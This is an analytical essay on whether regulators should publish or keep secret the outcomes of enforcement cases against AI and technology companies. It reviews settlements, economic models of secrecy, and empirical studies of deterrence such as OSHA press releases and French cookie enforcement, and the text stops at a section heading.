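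Companies generally have no duty to announce an SEC investigation, and they have good reasons not to. Institutional Investor's *SEC Investigating Your Company For Fraud?* describes a study in which companies that disclosed an investigation had returns 12.67% lower after a year than companies that stayed silent. Chief executives of the companies that disclosed were also 13.8 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs within two years. Disclosure may not have caused all of these differences, since companies in worse trouble may have felt more pressure to disclose.

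The 19% figure shouldn't be applied directly to technology regulation, because it covers every industry, its data end in 2017, and it measures what companies first disclosed, not what the SEC eventually published. Still, it shows how misleading a list of published cases can be. A compliance officer who reads every SEC order still doesn't see the investigations the agency dropped, including those it dropped because a company had fixed the problem in time.

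### State settlements

State attorneys general publish settlements too, and one of the earliest on generative AI came from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning the summaries almost never contained serious invented facts. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced that his office had found the claim was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

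The case ended in an assurance of voluntary compliance, a type of undertaking. Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. For five years, if the company advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers what kinds of data it used to train its products, the products' known limitations and how people might misuse the products. Under Texas law the assurance is not an admission, but a later breach counts as initial evidence that the company broke the consumer protection statute.

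Other vendors can copy these terms almost word for word, but they can't find out the true error rate, how the state's investigators tested the claim, or whether any patient was harmed. Pieces disputed the press release, arguing that it misrepresented an agreement that did not mention the safety of the company's products. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought worse of the software than the settlement supports.

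State activity has grown quickly since then. The *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) from Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, counts nine state actions on AI in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. But seven of those 12 were guidance or announcements of priorities, not cases against a company. Such publications can be more useful to other companies than a settlement because they explain what the state expects before anything goes wrong, but they contain no facts about actual failures.

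The law firm also found that 63 of the 259 state investigations and actions it tracked on privacy, security and AI (24.3%) had produced a monetary settlement. The firm suggests that most end without payment, often through an order to change something. That may be right, but the firm did not record when cases closed, so the other 196 presumably include some still open.

Finding published outcomes takes work. Troutman Pepper Locke gathered its data from hundreds of sources and notes that routine settlements are much harder to find than famous ones, though they often show more clearly what regulators expect. A large AI company can pay a law firm to search for settlements, but a small one may miss some.

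### Private lawsuits over chatbots

Private settlements can keep even the remedy secret. The January 2026 agreement between Character.AI, Google and the families suing them covered cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

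The parties to such settlements can sign a private contract and ask the court to dismiss the case, so a judge may never have sealed what people often call a sealed settlement. But courts usually have to approve settlements on behalf of children, and they may let the parties file the terms under seal.

Other chatbot makers could still learn a fair amount from the public part of the litigation. The families' complaints quoted conversations and criticized specific design choices, such as letting bots pose as real people and failing to keep children away from sexual material. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the design-defect claims and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A competitor's lawyers could conclude that a similar case was unlikely to be thrown out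 early on the grounds that the app was not a product or that its output was protected speech.

Because the settlement terms were undisclosed, competitors couldn't tell whether the companies had promised the families any changes to the product. No jury decided whether the design had contributed to a death. A trial might also have made public what the companies' staff knew about the risks to teenagers, and whether any safeguard they had tried worked. Competitors could copy Character.AI's public restrictions on minors, but couldn't tell from them how much danger the restrictions removed.

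A regulator could fill part of this gap without bringing a case. The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a general study and publish parts of what it learns. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, including Character.AI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It asked how they test for harm to children and what they do to limit it. The industry could learn more about safeguards from a published study than it did from the settlements, even if the study left out the names.

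### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea comes closest to the European practice of publishing named decisions. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced in April 2021 that it had fined Scatter Lab, the maker of a chatbot called Lee Luda, about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). The company had trained the bot on private messages people had submitted to its other apps, without properly telling them. In July 2023 the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for missing the deadline to report a leak of 687 Korean users' data. Both fines were small, but other developers could read what each company had done wrong.

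The commission's findings on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, published in April 2025, were even more useful, because any foreign developer planning to launch in South Korea could check its own data flows against them. The commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included the text people typed into the chatbot, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. The commission also listed what DeepSeek had changed and what it still had to do, including deleting the text it had already transferred. South Korean law also lets the commission order a company to announce its own punishment.

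Japan relies much more on persuasion, and its AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. Under Article 16, the government must analyze cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance, advice and information. The article does not mention naming companies, but while the bill was before parliament, the government indicated that it could name serious offenders when informing the public. How much other companies learn therefore depends on what officials choose to release.

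Japanese officials sometimes name companies. In June 2023 the privacy regulator published a warning to OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data for training without consent. In January 2026 the minister responsible for AI said publicly that the government had asked X to stop Grok from producing sexualized images of real people. Other developers can learn from such statements what worries the government, but the statements don't establish whether anyone broke the law.

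In China, officials often summon a company's managers for a talk, known as *yuetan*, in which they criticize its conduct and demand changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, can announce such a meeting or keep it private. In July 2025 it announced that it had summoned the US chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. The public cannot know how many companies it has summoned without an announcement.

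The Cyberspace Administration also publicizes selected results as a warning. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Chinese regulators also publish short summaries of "typical cases", which may identify the offender only as a technology company in a particular city. Other developers can see which conduct to avoid, such as offering face-swapping tools without consent. The summaries are usually too brief to show how a company fixed the problem, and the regulator alone decides which cases count as typical.

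## The economic case for and against secrecy

Economists have studied secrecy mainly in lawsuits where a company pays an injured person to keep quiet. Their models apply only partly to regulators, but they help show who gains from secrecy and who loses.

### When a company complies

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when

c < p × (F + R)

Here c is the cost of complying, p is the company's estimate of its chance of being caught, F is the fine, and R is the reputational loss, meaning the business it would lose if customers and investors found out.

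Publication mainly changes R and p. If nobody hears about a case, R is close to zero. A company that keeps reading about cases against its competitors will probably raise its estimate of p. Other companies also learn how large F tends to be, so publishing a light fine can backfire. A published remedy can lower c, because it is cheaper to copy a fix than to invent one.

A company's reputational loss from a published penalty can be much larger than the fine. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2015), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied listed companies that UK financial regulators penalized between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators usually announced a case only when it was over, together with the penalty, so the economists could link the fall in a company's share price to a single announcement. They estimated that reputational losses were nearly nine times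 the fines.

Suppose a company faces a £1 million fine, a £9 million reputational loss and a 10% chance of being caught. Its expected loss is £1 million if the regulator publishes the case and £100,000 if it doesn't. If compliance costs £500,000, the company will comply only if it expects publicity.

However, Armour and colleagues found these losses only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, and the losses were smaller for larger firms. Share prices did not react when the misconduct had hurt outsiders, which matters for AI because the victims are often outsiders. The pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged was not a passenger, and a cyberattack carried out with an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never paid the developer. A shocking enough accident could still scare customers away, but in many such cases most of the deterrence would have to come from the fine. In a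 column for VoxEU, the three economists concluded that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

### Secret settlements and product safety

*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models how secret settlements affect product safety. It compares two companies over two periods, one that settles lawsuits secretly and one that has committed to openness.

In the first period, the company buys a technology without knowing how safe it is. Customers don't know either, so they pay a price based on average safety. Some are hurt and complain to the company, which pays a settlement to those who can prove the product caused their injury. Each victim knows only about her own case, but the company sees all the complaints and can work out how often its product does harm.

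In the second period, the company can keep the technology or pay for a new one, whose safety is again unknown. Customers can see which it chose. If it kept the old technology and is open about its settlements, they know the harm rate too. If it settles secretly, they have to guess the harm rate from the price.

The company replaces the technology if its harm rate is above

h + k / (N × L)

where h is the average harm rate of a new technology, k is what a new one costs, N is the number of customers, and L is the total loss from each injury, including the cost of negotiating settlements. Secrecy lowers L, because victims who can't compare evidence win fewer settlements, and the two sides spend less on negotiating them. With a lower L, the company tolerates a higher harm rate before it invests in something safer.

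Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has 1,000 customers, a new technology costs $1 million, and the average technology injures 5% of customers. Each injury does $40,000 of harm, and settling a provable claim costs the two sides another $20,000 in total. If half of the victims can prove their claims, L is $50,000 and the company replaces any technology that injures more than 7% of customers. If secrecy lowers that share to a quarter, L falls to $45,000 and the cutoff rises to about 7.2%.

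The change is small because customers expect some injuries to go uncompensated, so they pay less for the product. The company still pays for most of the harm through this lower price. Bystanders' expected injuries don't lower the price in this way. When a product can hurt bystanders too, Daughety and Reinganum find that the company invests too little in safety even without secrecy, and secrecy can then make a bigger difference because it also suppresses the bystanders' claims.

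Secrecy can also reduce demand. A company with a dangerous product would like to charge as much as one with a safe product. Customers know this, so they become warier as the price rises, and some don't buy. The safest products have the highest prices and lose the most sales, so secrecy lowers the average safety of the products people buy even if it doesn't stop any victim from proving a claim. In another version of the model, all companies that keep their old technology charge the same price, so customers can't use the price to judge safety. Demand doesn't fall in this version, but companies tolerate even more harm than in the first.

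A company that chooses openness wins back the lost sales, but it pays more settlements, replaces its technology more often, and has to hire an outside auditor to convince customers that it is hiding nothing. If secrecy does not reduce the number of provable claims, the company would always be willing to pay something for openness. The more claims secrecy suppresses, the less the company would pay, and if it suppresses enough, the company may prefer secrecy even if the audit is free. Daughety and Reinganum observed that few companies, if any, commit to openness in practice. Their one example of a company paying for this kind of credibility concerns prices rather than safety. General Electric hired accountants to verify its promise to give earlier turbine buyers the same price cuts as later ones.

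Several of the model's assumptions do not fit AI developers:

- The company has no competitors, so the model leaves out cross-firm learning entirely.
- The company is liable for every injury that a victim can trace to its product, whether or not it was careless. Courts are still working out when AI developers are liable.
- Every victim notices the injury and complains. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never realize that the advice was the cause.
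- Customers learn about safety from the price, but many people use chatbots for free.
- The product stays the same for a whole period, while a developer can change how a model behaves within days.

The model doesn't fit regulators well either. It involves a victim who can sell her silence, which a regulator shouldn't do. A regulator can also demand documents and consider harm to bystanders. Most importantly, complaints in the model reach the company automatically and the company never has to decide what to tell an authority, so the model can't be used to determine whether publicity makes companies less candid.

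### Who pays for silence

An earlier paper, *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999), examines how secrecy changes settlement bargaining. In its scenario, one victim has sued a company, and there may be another who doesn't yet know that the company could be responsible. A trial would certainly alert the second victim, an open settlement might, and a secret settlement is the least likely to. The first victim can therefore offer to settle openly for one price or secretly for a higher one.

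They illustrate this with a leak of a hazardous chemical from a Xerox plant near Webster, New York. In 1988 Xerox paid about $4.75 million to two families who blamed it for illnesses including a rare cancer, and the judge sealed the records. Any neighbor who fell ill later would have had more trouble finding out about the case.

Part of the hush money comes from the trial costs that secrecy avoids. Offering two prices also helps the first victim learn how much the company has to fear, and so charge more. The rest is money the company would otherwise have spent on later claims, so in effect the second victim unknowingly helps pay for the first one's silence.

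When the first victim can sell silence to the company, that victim always gains and the second never does. The company can lose, because a victim who can offer it two prices sometimes extracts more than one who can't. For the same reason, allowing secrecy doesn't always make companies less careful. Daughety and Reinganum therefore support neither a general ban on secrecy nor general permission, and would leave the decision to judges.

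Daughety and Reinganum's later paper, *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (2002), is less favorable to secrecy. In its model, a company is equally culpable in two victims' cases, as it might be if it kept using the same shoddy materials, so the second victim can learn something about her own case from how the first one ended. Secrecy still makes the first case more likely to settle and reduces the total cost of trials. But the first victim gains less from secrecy than the second loses, and the company's expected liability falls, which weakens its incentive to make the product safer. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that courts should presume against secrecy in such cases, and could require parties who want it to testify, on penalty of perjury, that nobody else has been similarly affected.

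AI cases are probably closer to the 2002 model. Millions of people may use the same chatbot, so a design fault that harms one of them is likely to affect others.

Daughety and Reinganum found that moderately culpable companies, as well as the most culpable ones, pay to keep settlements secret. A competitor who learns only that a case was settled confidentially therefore can't tell whether the failure was serious.

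A model by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier comes closer to cross-firm learning. In it, one victim has claims against two companies, one after the other. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) explains that a trial against the first company shows the second how much harm is at stake, and the second adjusts its precautions. If the first case settles, the second company has much less information. Publicity has a drawback here too, because the victim may take the first case to trial too often to influence the second company.

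### Arguments for secrecy

Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, objected that the usual economic arguments for and against secrecy are too simple. Defenders often say that secrecy makes cases easier to settle and point out that companies will pay for silence, while critics point out that silence hurts outsiders. Neither side had looked closely at how people would respond to a ban on secrecy.

Moss argues that a ban on secret settlements could not effectively cover those reached before anyone files a lawsuit. Companies that wanted secrecy would therefore have a reason to settle earlier, which also costs less. Published settlement amounts would help both sides agree on what a case is worth. More disclosure would also help safe companies, because customers who can't tell which products are dangerous may avoid the whole industry. Other effects count against a ban, and Moss concludes that economists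 can't predict the overall result, so economics gives no reason to reject one.

Researchers have since tested the settlement argument directly. In 2018 California banned agreements that hide the facts in lawsuits over sexual harassment, sexual assault and sex discrimination. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles before and after the change. Cases still settled, at most a modest share took longer, and there was no convincing evidence that the parties fought harder. The number of new cases may have fallen slightly, which would fit Moss's prediction about earlier settlements but could have other causes. Lawyers said settlement amounts had held steady or risen, though this rests on only about two dozen interviews.

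Levmore and Fagan (2018) argued in *Semi-Confidential Settlements in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases* that disclosing the substance of a settlement but not the payment is sometimes better than full secrecy or full openness. The California law still lets the parties hide the amount, so the Los Angeles results don't show what would happen if everything became public. Harassment cases also differ from technology cases in many ways. But companies keep settling with the FTC even though it publishes the terms, so the settlement argument looks fairly weak as a reason for regulators to keep outcomes secret.

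A more serious argument for secrecy is that it encourages candor. Regulators depend on companies for most of the facts, and a company may reveal less if it expects competitors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its report. The size of this effect has to be measured because theory can't determine it.

Companies have legitimate trade secrets, but these usually justify redactions, not total secrecy. A regulator can explain that a car failed to detect a person underneath it without publishing the detection software. Disclosure is harder to decide when the detail most useful to competitors is also the one that gives the company its advantage. Companies might invest less in safety improvements if they had to give every one away.

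Fairness to the company is the strongest reason for secrecy before a regulator has proved anything. A company that settles may not have broken the law, and if reputational losses are several times the fine, publicity can hurt it more than the penalty does. In the period that Armour and colleagues studied, the UK's Financial Services Authority generally released nothing about an investigation until it had ended, and what it then released had to be fair to the company. The authority made occasional exceptions, such as to bring witnesses forward, and relaxed the restriction shortly after January 2011. Fairness is a much weaker reason for hiding a violation that the regulator has established after hearing the company's defense.

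Finally, an account of how someone got past an AI model's safeguards can help attackers as well as other developers. This is a good reason to withhold the exact method, or to delay publishing it until developers have fixed the weakness, but rarely to hide that the incident happened or what harm it did.

### Weighing candor against learning

A simple calculation shows how candor and learning trade off. If q is the chance that a company reports an incident, and t is the share of the lesson that reaches its peers, learning per incident is q × t. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

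| Policy | q | t | Learning per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Publication | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Publication, with much less reporting | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Secrecy, with good anonymized summaries | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

In this example, companies report nine incidents in ten under secrecy, but only 30% of each lesson reaches their peers. Publication cuts reporting to five in ten, yet peers learn more overall because 80% of each lesson reaches them. This remains true unless q, the reporting rate under publication, falls below about 0.34 (0.9 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8). Publication could therefore drive away more than 60% of the reports that companies would make in secret before peers learned less. But secrecy produces more learning if the regulator can raise t, the share of each lesson that reaches peers under secrecy, to 0.5 by circulating good summaries without names.

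The calculation treats all incidents as equally important. If publicity mainly discourages reports of the worst ones, it does more damage than calculated, and the regulator also misses those incidents. On the other hand, the calculation ignores deterrence, which could reduce the number of incidents.

A legal duty to report should keep q high, but only if the reports are honest. Cruise filed its required reports but left out the dragging, so such a filing should not count fully toward q.

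Evidence on q comes from confidential reporting systems in fields such as aviation and medicine, and from how companies deal with regulators once their cases become public. Evidence on t comes from studies of whether companies copy the remedies imposed on others, and whether they change their products or only their paperwork.

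## Whether publicized cases deter other firms

The strongest evidence that publicizing one company's violations changes how others behave comes from US workplace safety. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found that a release about one site led nearby sites in the same industry to break far fewer safety rules. An internal OSHA rule made the choice of which cases to publicize close to random, so the results are more convincing than most.

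### OSHA's press releases

OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of the workplaces under OSHA's rules. Before 2009, OSHA's regional offices decided for themselves how to handle publicity, and some issued almost no press releases. In May 2009 headquarters told them to issue one whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in three regions). The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

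Simply comparing publicized and unpublicized cases would be misleading, because OSHA publicized the worst sites, and their neighbors may also have been unusually dangerous. A regression discontinuity design gets around this by comparing the neighbors of sites just above and just below the penalty cutoff for a press release. A site with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, because the exact amount depends partly on how tough the inspector is and what she happens to check. But only the $41,000 site qualifies for a press release. If its neighbors later do better than the neighbors of the $39,000 site, the release is the likely reason.

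The design would fail if employers or inspectors could nudge penalties to one side of the cutoff. OSHA never announced the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign that penalties bunched just below it. When he repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, crossing $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that figure.

Johnson (2017) gives the arithmetic in an earlier draft of the paper. OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. When inspectors later visited other sites in the same sector within 5 km, they found 0.45 fewer violations on average if the first site's penalty had been above the cutoff. As only about a quarter of the sites got a release because of the cutoff, the effect of an actual release must have been about four times as large:

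0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations near sites below the cutoff, so this is a fall of 73%. The raw difference was only about 19%. The 73% estimate assumes that crossing the cutoff affected the neighbors only through press releases. This seems reasonable, since a slightly larger penalty would hardly matter to a neighbor who hadn't heard about it.

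The improvement lasted for at least three years. It shrank with distance but was still detectable among sites up to 50 km away. Sites in other sectors did not improve at any distance.

Johnson also measured injuries by counting the inspections OSHA opened after a death or an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. In the 2017 draft, a penalty above the cutoff led to 47% fewer of these inspections at nearby sites over three years. But scaling this figure up in the same way as the violations would imply that accidents fell by more than 100%, which is impossible. Such accidents are rare, and the estimate is better evidence that injuries fell than of how much they fell.

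The study's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a release, OSHA inspected about 311 other sites in the same industry within 50 km, and violations there were 30% lower. An earlier study had found that inspecting a site reduces later violations there by 48%. These rounded figures give 311 × 30 ÷ 48, or about 194 inspections, close to the published 210.

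The 2017 draft put the figure lower, at 40 or more, mainly because it counted sites within 5 km. Both versions leave out any effect an inspection has on neighboring sites, so they probably somewhat overstate the effect of a press release relative to an inspection. OSHA also has to inspect a site before it can issue a release about it.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. The cutoff design deals with most of this objection, because other influences on safety should be about the same on both sides of $40,000. It does not address Foulke's other point, that an employer with many small violations would never reach the cutoff. According to Johnson, the first Trump administration ended the policy.

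### Why the neighbors improved

Johnson's main explanation is that employers feared workers might quit or demand better conditions after reading about violations. He tested this with two rough measures of workers' bargaining power: how common unions were in the county, and whether the state had a right-to-work law, which lets workers refuse to pay union dues. Where unions were weak, press releases had no detectable effect. In the more unionized counties, a release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection, whether or not the inspected site had a union.

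This evidence is weaker than the main result because states don't adopt right-to-work laws at random, and places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways. For example, Johnson (2022) reported in a talk that press releases also had larger effects where local newspapers were strong.

Customers can also react to publicized cases. Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier a week after OSHA issued a press release about it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

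Johnson found that other kinds of violation fell by at least as much as those described in the releases. If managers had read the releases as a guide to what OSHA was cracking down on, they would have fixed the described violations first. So the neighbors seem to have improved their compliance generally, which is good evidence of deterrence but not of cross-firm learning.

Fear of workers could affect AI companies differently. Unions are rare there, but sought-after researchers have individual bargaining power because they can easily find other jobs. Johnson suggested that social media could take over some of the role of local news. In the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), he mentioned workers at Google and Starbucks who use social media to publicize their employers' bad practices.

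However, a missing guardrail endangers the people who work next to it, while an AI failure mostly hurts customers and outsiders. An AI company's staff would have to threaten to leave to protect other people. Some probably would, but Johnson's results come from workers who were protecting themselves.

### Fines against paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found a similarly large effect from fines. They studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, which have to report how much pollution they discharge into waterways each month. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across the state, and in the second year it was still down by 27%. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Only a little over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so the 64%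 fall amounts to between one and two percentage points.

Formal sanctions without a fine, including consent orders, had no detectable effect. This should worry technology regulators, who often close cases with orders or reprimands that carry no fine. The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one, as a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about another 1%.

Regulators don't choose at random when to fine a mill. A state that is getting tougher may fine one mill while pressing the others in private, and the estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of the private pressure. The mills also reported their own pollution, so some may have started hiding violations after seeing a neighbor punished. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing reports made after fines with an inspector present to those made without one, and found no significant difference.

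They also did not measure whether managers at the other mills knew about the fines. They inferred it from the fall in violations.

### What managers remember

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, picked eight cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced serious penalties in 2000. They telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each of 233 facilities, mostly in the same industry and state as one of the cases. Only 42% recognized that case.

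The managers also knew little about fines in general. The median manager could recall eight fines anywhere in the country over the previous year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year. Most of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case guessed far too low. Part of the reason may be that an EPA press release doesn't always lead to news coverage. Thornton and colleagues checked 40 releases and found that only ten had received wide coverage, typically because of a fine above $4 million or a long prison sentence.

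Even so, 63% of the facilities said they had at some point acted after hearing about a penalty elsewhere. Mostly they had reviewed their existing programs, but about a third had installed new equipment. Facilities whose managers could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted. But managers who thought violators were likely to be caught and fined were no more likely to have acted than those who didn't.

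Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminds well-meaning companies to check that they are following the rules, and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. The survey relied on managers' own accounts and asked whether they had ever acted on such news, so it can't show how much effect any one case had. But the researchers estimated, using several assumptions, that 10–20% of the facilities had responded to the specific case they were asked about.

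*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan 2005), a companion study based on interviews in two industries, found that years of steady inspection and enforcement mattered much more than individual cases. Similarly, in a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38% of companies had changed something over three years after hearing about inspections, but only 14% had done so after hearing about penalties against other firms.

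### Whether the findings conflict

The survey is compatible with the other two studies on whether publicized cases change behavior. Johnson, like Shimshack and Ward, measured violations, while Thornton and colleagues measured memory, and a manager can fix something and later forget what prompted her to do it. The press releases Johnson studied also appeared in the local paper, a few kilometers from the sites that improved, whereas the EPA cases could have been at the other end of the state.

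Still, violations are unlikely to fall by 73% if most managers never hear about the case. Workers or their unions may have read the news and pressured managers who missed it. The improvement may also have come mainly from the worst sites, and Johnson did find that a release had an especially large effect on the chance of a site having more than four violations.

The researchers disagree more clearly about why companies respond. Shimshack and Ward think a fine convinces other mills that the regulator is serious. Thornton and colleagues found little sign that hearing about penalties made managers expect to be punished, and Johnson's evidence suggests that companies respond because of workers. If workers or reminders matter most, naming the company and describing what it did may do more good than a larger penalty. If Shimshack and Ward are right, publicity without a fine may achieve very little.

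### Cookies in France

The best evidence from technology regulation concerns cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. France's CNIL published new rules in October 2020, gave websites until the end of March 2021 to comply, and then started enforcing them. It issued 94 orders to comply and, between 2020 and 2022, imposed eight sanctions worth €421 million, including well-publicized fines on Google, Facebook and Amazon.

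Meanwhile, the CNIL monitored the use of third-party cookies, which mostly belong to advertising and analytics companies, on the 1,000 most popular sites in France. According to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), the share of sites that placed more than six of these cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24% in January 2021 to 12% in August 2022. The share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%.

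These are large changes, but the CNIL had no comparison group, and it had contacted many sites directly. The fall from 24% to 12% is a net change of about 120 sites. The CNIL sent 94 orders, mostly after checks that focused on popular sites. It also wrote to large sites that placed cookies from more than six outside domains without consent, according to CookieFirst, a company that sells cookie banners. So the measure that improved most was close to the one the CNIL had used to choose sites to warn. For many of these sites, a letter from the regulator is a much simpler explanation than news about Google's fine. Google had also announced in 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, so some sites may already have been moving away from them.

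Independent researchers confirm that practice changed. Rossi and Hemont (2023) found that all the French sites they examined were non-compliant in 2020, while in 2021 most asked visitors to opt in. But publicity did not end the violations, since Google and Shein were also fined over cookies in September 2025.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison between countries that the CNIL lacked. The study used web archives to reconstruct old versions of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of cookie banners with a button to reject all cookies rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The share tended to be higher in countries where regulators had issued more guidance and taken more enforcement action.

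This is a correlation, and guidance and enforcement usually come together, so it is hard to say which one worked. Countries with active regulators may also have citizens who care more about privacy. The software found only about half of the banners that people found by hand, which probably affects the exact percentages more than the trend. One of the researchers works at the CNIL.

Many sites get their banners from specialist suppliers. Dimova and colleagues found that these suppliers did not converge on lawful designs in response to enforcement. They had expected convergence because one change to a template can fix thousands of sites. Among the five most popular suppliers, one had a reject button on 55% of its customers' pages and another on only 13%. Most of the improvement came from website owners, who are legally responsible for obtaining consent. A published case may therefore do little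 to change the behavior of a company that sees the legal risk as its customers' problem.

### Privacy fines and data breaches

There is less evidence on whether GDPR fines deter other companies. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examines the period around the CNIL's €50 million fine against Google in January 2019, the most prominent of the law's early penalties. Visits to websites covered by the GDPR had fallen furthest relative to other sites around that time. But the decline began before the fine, and the analysis can't separate the fine's effect from the existing trend. It also measures website use rather than compliance with the law.

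Any improvement after 2018 could be due to the law itself rather than to publicized cases. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers that had to follow the GDPR with publishers that didn't, and estimates that the law removed about four trackers per publisher. A before-and-after study of fines could easily include some of this reduction in its estimate of the fines' effect. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that trackers share less information with each other than before, but that the industry's structure is largely the same.

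Announced fines may also deter other firms less than their size suggests. Ireland's regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies by 2025 but had collected only about €20 million, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*. Appeals can delay payment for years. Other large companies presumably know this, so they probably expect a smaller penalty than the one announced.

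Research on data breaches comes closer to measuring how companies react to a competitor's failure. A 2021 study by Musaib Ashraf, summarized in ScienceGate's *material weaknesses* listing, found that after breaches at their peers, companies that had not been hacked reported fewer material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in financial reporting controls. This suggests that bad news about one company can improve governance at others. However, a wave of attacks may lead auditors and boards across an industry to tighten controls even if they haven't studied any particular breach. Better financial controls also don't necessarily mean better security.

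Companies can also respond by holding more cash to pay for a breach of their own, which helps them survive an attack but doesn't prevent one. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* reports that hacked companies raised their cash from 23% to almost 27% of assets, and that the increase spilled over to their peers.

Publicity may improve how a breached company responds. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) finds that breached companies hire more security staff, lawyers and public relations people, and that public attention shifts the balance toward security staff. This finding does not show whether competitors' hiring shifts in the same way.

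### From thousands of sites to a few AI developers

The better studies all count things that an outsider can see, such as safety violations, discharges, cookies and reject buttons. None of them tests whether managers understood why the first company had failed. That understanding hardly matters for a missing guardrail, because OSHA's rules already state what to install. An AI developer that reads about a competitor's penalty may have no such rule to follow, and for some failures nobody may yet know a reliable fix. Publicity can raise the expected cost of breaking a rule without showing companies how to prevent the failure, so deterrence should work best on the parts of AI safety that they already know how to do, such as reporting incidents on time, restricting access to a model or running a promised test before release.

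Johnson's study covers thousands of inspections, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. The paper mills are closer in number, with only about nine for each regulator. In such a small group, the others can learn a lot from one fine about how the regulator will treat them. AI developers are also much less likely than the managers in the telephone survey to miss an important case, because their lawyers follow the regulator and the press follows the industry.

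But because of that press coverage, a regulator's announcement adds less to what people already know. An OSHA release, by contrast, was often the only news about a local factory's safety record. Gunningham and colleagues also found that large companies worried far less about deterrence of any kind than small and medium-sized ones did, and the leading AI developers are very large.

Johnson found that firms in other sectors did not react, which suggests that the type of case also matters. A published order about a drugstore's facial recognition or a robotaxi's crash report may do little to change a company that makes chatbots, even if that company could make the same underlying mistake.

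Researchers will also struggle to measure deterrence among AI developers. There are too few developers for a design like Johnson's, and much of what regulators know about failures comes from the developers' own reports. If those reports became rarer after a large public fine, the cause could be safer models or companies' greater reluctance to report.

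## Whether firms copy the remedies imposed on others

Six things have to happen before the lesson from one company's failure makes another company safer. Someone has to describe the failure, identify its cause and set out a specific remedy. The other company then has to read this account, judge it relevant to its own products and carry out the remedy.

The losses at each step multiply. As an invented example, if 80% of lessons survive each of the six steps, about 26% survive all of them (0.8⁶). If vague remedies reduce the share surviving one step to 10%, the total drops to about 3%, and it couldn't rise above 10% even if the other five steps lost nothing. This is why the share of a lesson that reaches peers (t in the earlier comparison of secrecy and publication) can be small even when the regulator publishes a lot.

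### Describing a failure and finding its cause

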